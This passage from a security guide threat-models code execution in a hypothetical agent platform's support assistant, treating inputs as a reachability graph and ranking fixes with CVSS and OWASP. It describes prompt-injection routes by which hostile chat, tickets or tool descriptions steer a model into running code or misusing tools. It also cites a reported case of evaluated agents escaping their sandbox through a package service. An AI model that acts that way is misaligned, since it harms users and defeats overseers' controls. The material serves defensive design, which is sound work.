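It works better for the shop's staff to start from the places where the server runs code and work backwards than to list everything that enters their platform and ask whether each item is dangerous. That list would be long and would probably still omit some of the inputs that caused trouble in Langflow, such as a web page in another browser tab.

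### The procedure

1. List every code-execution path, and next to each one write the role that the operators mean to use it.
2. For each path, work backwards to everything that can change what runs there.
3. Record who controls each of those things.
4. Mark the boundaries: authorisation checks, isolation and informed approval.
5. List what the running code can reach.
6. Rank what is left.
7. Repeat the work when someone adds a node, connects another system or changes a role.

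The manual covers the obvious paths in step 1. To find the others, someone has to check every setting that accepts a command, a file path, a template or free-form options, and every feature that runs what a model has written. If the operators can't say which role a path is for, they should treat everyone as lower-trust for that path until they decide.

In step 2, the test for each thing is whether changing it could change which code runs. People tend to stop tracing too early, usually at a place where the platform stores something. "The command comes from the flow database" is true but doesn't show who wrote the command. The search should continue until it reaches a person or an outside organisation.

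Step 3 resembles the first pass recommended in the *AI Security Overview* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. In that pass, reviewers draw the flow of data, instructions and actions through the system, list the items at each step, and assign an owner or supplier to each one. An item's owner doesn't always control its contents, as the delivery notes in the shop's database show, so the inventory needs one column for the owner and another for whoever controls the contents.

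A boundary should go on the list in step 4 only after somebody has tested it. For an authorisation check, that means logging in as an editor and sending the server the request that the check should refuse.

### Inputs as a graph

Working backwards in this way solves a standard graph theory problem called reachability. A directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows. Here the points are people, files, settings, stored data and running programs. An arrow goes from *u* to *v* if a change in *u* can change *v* in a way that could supply or alter the code that runs. One point, *h*, stands for code running on the host with the platform's privileges.

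Let L be the set of lower-trust inputs. An input in L belongs in the threat model if some chain of arrows leads from it to *h*. A boundary deletes an arrow. If B is the set of deleted arrows, the inputs that can still run code on the host are

R(B) = { x in L : a chain of arrows leads from x to *h* without using any arrow in B }

The defenders want R(B) to be empty. To find R(B), they start at *h*, follow the remaining arrows backwards and mark every point they reach. They need to look at each arrow only once, so the work stays manageable even when the number of possible routes is enormous, and they can do it for one flow on a whiteboard.

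A filter doesn't delete an arrow. A strict allowlist does, if every value it accepts is safe.

People need their own points in the drawing, with arrows for the inputs that reach them. A single arrow from "administrator" to "tool-server settings" looks safe only because the drawing omits the arrows to the administrator from the flow files she imports and the web pages she opens while logged in.

Language models need similar care. A model deserves only as much trust as its least trusted input, as Brauchler (2025) told the Black Hat security conference in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from NCC Group, which sells security testing, adds that any second model that reads the first one's output inherits this low trust. The graph therefore has an arrow to the model from every text it reads, and an arrow from the model to everything it writes.

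Some of these arrows take days to have an effect. *Every Component Passed Review* (2026), a talk at the TROOPERS security conference, gives the example of a summary from one user's session on Tuesday that becomes context for another user on Friday. Someone who watched only one conversation would miss that arrow.

The graph omits two important details. First, it cannot show that an attack needs two inputs at once. In the Flowise database attack, for example, an uploaded file was harmless until a setting named it. Reachability marks both the upload and the setting, which errs on the side of caution but may suggest two repairs where one would be enough. Second, the graph does not show how often each step succeeds. A model that follows a hostile instruction once in a thousand attempts gets the same arrow as a server that runs every command it receives, so the ranking stage has to account for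 the difference.

### A support assistant with twelve inputs

Suppose the shop's chatbot has grown into a support assistant, running on an invented platform that combines features of Flowise and Langflow. It has two code-execution paths. The first is a warehouse tool that the platform starts through stdio MCP, which the operators mean only administrators to configure. The second is an analysis step for questions such as "which of my orders arrived late?", in which a language model writes a short Python program and an evaluator runs it inside the server's process. The operators expected the model to write calculations and never meant any person to choose that code.

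To keep the two paths separate, we assume that the deployer sets the analysis step's model and instructions in deployment variables, and that the step reads only the five kinds of text the table lists for it.

| Input | Who controls its contents | Path it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator edits | The shop's administrators (trusted) | Tool-server launch |
| Deployment variables | The deployer (trusted) | Both |
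| Editor edits | Staff who build flows | Tool-server launch |
| Imported flows | Whoever wrote the file | Tool-server launch |
| Request overrides | Anyone with the website's API key | Tool-server launch |
| Web pages opened in a logged-in browser | Whoever wrote the page | Tool-server launch |
| Packages fetched at launch | The package's publisher | Tool-server launch |
| Public chat | Anyone | Evaluator |
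| Uploaded documents | Customers, and whoever gave them the file | Evaluator |
| Ticket text | Warehouse staff and couriers | Evaluator |
| Database rows | Customers, through delivery notes | Evaluator |
| Tool descriptions | The courier firm that runs a web-based tool server | Evaluator |

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. A tool server describes each of its tools in plain language so the model can tell when to use it, and the model reads that description along with the rest of its input.

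Each input counts once, under the channel by which it arrives. An editor who types into the public chat is using public chat. Written as arrows, the lower-trust part of the graph looks like this:

```text
editor edits, request overrides            -> tool-server settings
imported flows, web pages -> staff account -> tool-server settings
tool-server settings, fetched packages     -> launch -> host
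chat, documents, tickets, rows, tool descriptions
                                  -> model -> evaluator -> host
```

With no boundaries in place, all ten lower-trust inputs can run code on the host.

The shop first restricts tool-server configuration to administrators. The check has to cover overrides and previews as well as the settings form, and the key in the website must not be one that an administrator created. If the shop does this correctly, it can remove editor edits and request overrides from the inventory, which leaves eight inputs. Three of them still lead to the tool-server launch. Imported flows and web pages do so by acting through an administrator. The third is the warehouse tool's package, because the server fetches the publisher's latest release at launch.

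Next, the deployer moves the tool servers into a pinned list, a file outside the application that the platform can read but not change. Each entry is complete, including the package version, and flows refer to it by name. An imported flow can now choose from the list, but neither it nor a web page that uses an administrator's session can add to it. Fixing the version isn't quite enough to stop the publisher, because many packages let the installer fetch any recent version of their dependencies. The deployer therefore installs the tool and its dependencies in advance, so the launch downloads nothing. Five inputs remain, and all lead to the evaluator.

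Finally, the shop moves the evaluator into an isolated container without the server's privileges, files or credentials. A customer may still get the model to write a hostile program, but it will run in the container rather than on the host, so the count is now zero.

### How much the order and the assumptions matter

The shop could have cut every route from the lower-trust inputs to the host with two changes, the pinned list and the isolated evaluator. The list stops editor edits and request overrides as well as the three inputs that the administrators-only rule doesn't stop. In graph terms, the two changes form a cut, a set of deleted arrows that separates the inputs from the host. The administrators-only rule is still worth having because a shop can often introduce it the same afternoon and it offers some protection if the list has a gap.

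The counts also depend heavily on the assumption about the analysis step. On many platforms, an editor could rewrite the step's instructions or point it at a different model. An imported flow could contain its own instructions, an override could replace them for one request, and a hostile page could change them through a logged-in user's session. All four inputs would then reach the evaluator as well as the tool-server launch.

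| State of the platform | Inputs left if the deployer fixes the analysis step | Inputs left if flows can change it |
|---|---|---|
| No boundaries | 10 | 10 |
| Only administrators configure tool servers | 8 | 10 |
| Tool servers come from the pinned list | 5 | 9 |
| The evaluator is isolated | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the administrators-only rule changes nothing, and the pinned list removes only the package. A team that had fixed only its tool servers would be badly wrong to report the problem half solved. An input with two routes to the host is safe only when both are cut, which is the main practical reason to draw the graph instead of checking inputs one path at a time.

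### What remains at zero

The count covers only code on the host. A customer's message can still steer the model, which has tools. OWASP uses the term "tool misuse" for an attacker getting an agent to do harm within its existing permissions. In one scenario from OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against AI agents, a booking system reserves 500 seats instead of one. Similarly, the shop's assistant might open 500 warehouse tickets or look up another customer's order.

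OWASP (2026) lists the wider problem, excessive agency, third among its risks for applications built on language models. In the announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security products for agents, said that expert judgement matches the record of real incidents most clearly on this risk.

NCC Group recommends hiding a function's arguments from the model wherever possible. For the order lookup, the shop's code would take the customer's number from her login session, not from the model, so no message could fetch another customer's order. NCC Group also advises blocking a model's access to powerful functions while untrusted text is in its context. That is harder for a support assistant, since nearly everything it reads is untrusted. For tickets and refunds, a confirmation button outside the model's control is probably more realistic.

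If the shop copies the whole order table into the isolated evaluator's container so that the model can analyse it, a customer's program can read all the orders and print them in the chat. The container should receive only the rows that this customer may see. The shop should also trust the program's output no more than it trusts the customer, because the output may contain her instructions to a model that reads it.

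Isolation can also fail through services that the container is allowed to use. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* cites an August 2026 postmortem by OpenAI. It described agents under evaluation that used an internal package service to get unauthorised internet access and to share a message board. The agents re-established both after OpenAI had closed them. OWASP concludes that a sandbox review has to cover every service the sandbox can reach and what each service lets it do. For example, a container that only needs to download packages shouldn't be able to publish them.

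The pinned list is now the most valuable file on the server, because whoever can change it can run code on the host. It belongs in the inventory as a separate input, subject to the same questions about who controls it. If the shop keeps the master copy in a code repository, everyone who can approve a change there effectively has the deployer's power. The platform's own account must not be able to write to the file. Otherwise, before the evaluator was isolated, a program it ran could have added an entry that would still be there after the repair.

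### Ranking with CVSS, and what the scores omit

Few organisations can make every change at once, so they have to prioritise, and many start with CVSS. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, which CVSS 3.1 calls unchanged scope, the base score is the sum of an impact score and an exploitability score, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

Running arbitrary code normally gets the highest rating for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each of the three ratings has the value 0.56, so

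impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

For an attack that comes over a network and needs no special conditions,

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × PR × UI ≈ 5.38 × PR × UI

PR is the value for privileges required, and UI depends on whether another person has to do something, such as click.

| Who attacks | PR | UI | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator | 0.27 | 0.85 | 1.23 | 7.2 |
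| Someone with an ordinary account | 0.62 | 0.85 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| An outsider who needs one click | 0.85 | 0.62 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| An outsider who needs no help | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.89 | 9.8 |

Two analysts can calculate correctly and still score the same path differently if they choose different attackers. After the shop's first change, only administrators can configure tool servers. An analyst who described the remaining problem as "an administrator can run commands" would score it 7.2, and might reasonably add that administrators are allowed to. An analyst who treated the attacker as a stranger whose flow file an administrator imports would score it 8.8.

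The decision about scope can matter even more. OSV's vector for the Flowise import flaw, the string of abbreviations behind its 9.9, lists scope as changed, meaning the damage extends beyond the vulnerable program to something under separate control. With unchanged scope, the flaw would score 8.8. For the administrator's attack, changed scope raises the score from 7.2 to 9.1. Whether the host counts as separate from a platform that runs on it is a matter of interpretation, so a defender comparing two published scores should also compare their vectors.

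The two scores of 8.8 in the table are equal because the formula multiplies the same two numbers in a different order. CVSS has no term for how many people could carry out an attack. Perhaps a dozen employees hold ordinary accounts at the shop, whereas anyone in the world can post a flow file and wait for a click.

An organisation can adjust a published score for its own circumstances, such as how valuable its data is, but when impact is already at the top of the scale, the adjustment can only lower the score. A 9.8 falls to 8.0 if the shop marks everything on a test server as unimportant, but stays at 9.8 if it marks everything on the main server as critical. A platform that holds a whole company's cloud credentials therefore can't score higher than one that holds a single order table.

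A CVSS score is also a poor measure of how reliably a model obeys a hostile instruction. A scorer can record that an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, which lowers a score of 9.8 to 8.1. The lower score may suit the package and the tool descriptions, because an attacker must first take over a publisher's account or a courier firm's server. It suits public chat less well, because an attacker there can try again.

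CISA also uses a different method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which replaces the single number with a few questions. CISA assessed the Flowise flaw on 22 April 2026 and recorded the results in the CVE record from which OSV takes its entry. It found that a working demonstration of the flaw existed, that attackers could not automate the attack, and that a successful attack gave total control. These answers are more useful than a single number for scheduling work, because a flaw that attackers can automate leaves less time to respond. The method still doesn't cover what the server connects to.

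To rank its inputs, the shop can record who could supply each one, what else has to happen before the code runs, and what the code would reach. Public chat and uploaded documents come first, because anyone can use them without waiting for an employee. Request overrides rank with them if the website's key is visible in the page. Ticket text and delivery notes follow closely, then imported flows and hostile web pages, which need a click, and then editor edits. The package and the tool descriptions require the most preparation, though a successful attack on a popular package would affect many companies at once.

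The shop has to schedule boundaries rather than inputs, and one boundary may deal with several inputs. By this ranking, the shop should isolate the evaluator first, although that came last in the worked example. If isolation takes weeks, the shop can turn off the analysis step in the meantime, but customers will then have to count their late orders themselves.

### How other methods compare

A data-flow diagram, the usual starting point for threat modelling, shows outside parties, processes and data stores, with arrows for the data moving between them and lines where the level of trust changes. The graph described here keeps only the arrows that can affect what runs, so it would omit the order database's link to the invoicing program. A data-flow diagram is still worth drawing first because it is a good way to discover channels. Its weakness is that authority doesn't always travel with data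 in an obvious way. For example, a hostile page that borrows an administrator's session would probably appear, if at all, as an ordinary request from her own browser.

STRIDE, which came out of Microsoft, is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (someone can deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Reviewers often apply it to each part of a data-flow diagram. It covers problems that the inventory leaves out, such as a customer who runs up the shop's model bill. But reviewers assess each part separately, so in the Langflow archive attack they might rate a disclosure in the document parser as moderate and find nothing wrong with the login page or the code editor. The danger came from the order in which an attacker could use the three, and a chain of arrows records that order.

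OWASP's guidance on agents is closer to the subject. Readers of its guide check whether an agent decides its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools or system commands, depends on authentication, needs human involvement, or works with other agents. The guide lists a group of threats for each "yes". For the shop's assistant, the question about tools points to the threats of unexpected code execution, which covers the evaluator, and supply-chain compromise, which covers the fetched package and arguably the imported flow. OWASP (2025) also includes both in its separate list of the ten main risks for agents.

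The other tool-server inputs are harder to match to the guide's threats. Editor edits and overrides might come under "privilege compromise", although OWASP's scenarios for that threat mostly involve agents gaining permissions rather than people configuring them. The borrowed browser session is a general web problem, which OWASP deliberately leaves to its other publications. This division makes sense for OWASP, but a team that read only the guide for agents could miss a way for an outsider to take over its server.

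OWASP considered the established methods and chose not to follow any, reasoning that a formal method can put off newcomers. It says that STRIDE has to be extended for AI and points readers to MAESTRO, which Huang (2025) introduced for this purpose in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. MAESTRO divides a system into architectural layers, and the analyst looks for threats in each.

A team can also work forwards from the inputs. Schneider, in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, starts from the input surfaces, which include retrieved documents, emails, replies from outside services and MCP tool descriptions, and follows an attack through the agent. This doesn't require a complete list of code-execution paths. A backward search can't find the inputs to a path that nobody knows about, and before August 2026 few defenders would have listed Flowise's database options. But a forward search misses any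 input that the team didn't think of as one, such as a package. A team with enough time should do both and investigate wherever the results disagree.

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) proposes a shortcut, which is to treat the language model itself as an attacker and deny it anything an attacker shouldn't have. For the evaluator, this gives the right answer without a list of five inputs, because nobody would let an attacker run Python on the host. I'd use the shortcut whenever the shop can follow it fully. If the model has to keep some powerful tool, the shop still needs the longer inventory to find which source to remove or restrict.

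### When something changes

OWASP warns that even a small update to a model, prompt, retrieval source or tool can invalidate earlier security evidence, and recommends testing again after each change. With the graph, most of these retests are short. When somebody adds a connection from *u* to *v*, the defenders check whether *v* already leads to the host. If it does, *u* and everything that leads to *u* now lead to the host too. If it doesn't, they only need to add the arrow to the graph and include it in later checks.

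Suppose that three months after the count reached zero, the shop gives the assistant a tool for reporting faults in its own software. The tool can open issues in the company's code repository and commit small corrections. The same repository holds the pinned list of tool servers, and the server installs the latest version every night. The platform's settings, roles and sandbox are unchanged, but the model can now change the list that determines which tool servers the host launches. The count is back to five because public chat, uploaded documents, ticket text, database rows and tool descriptions can all cause code to run on the host again.
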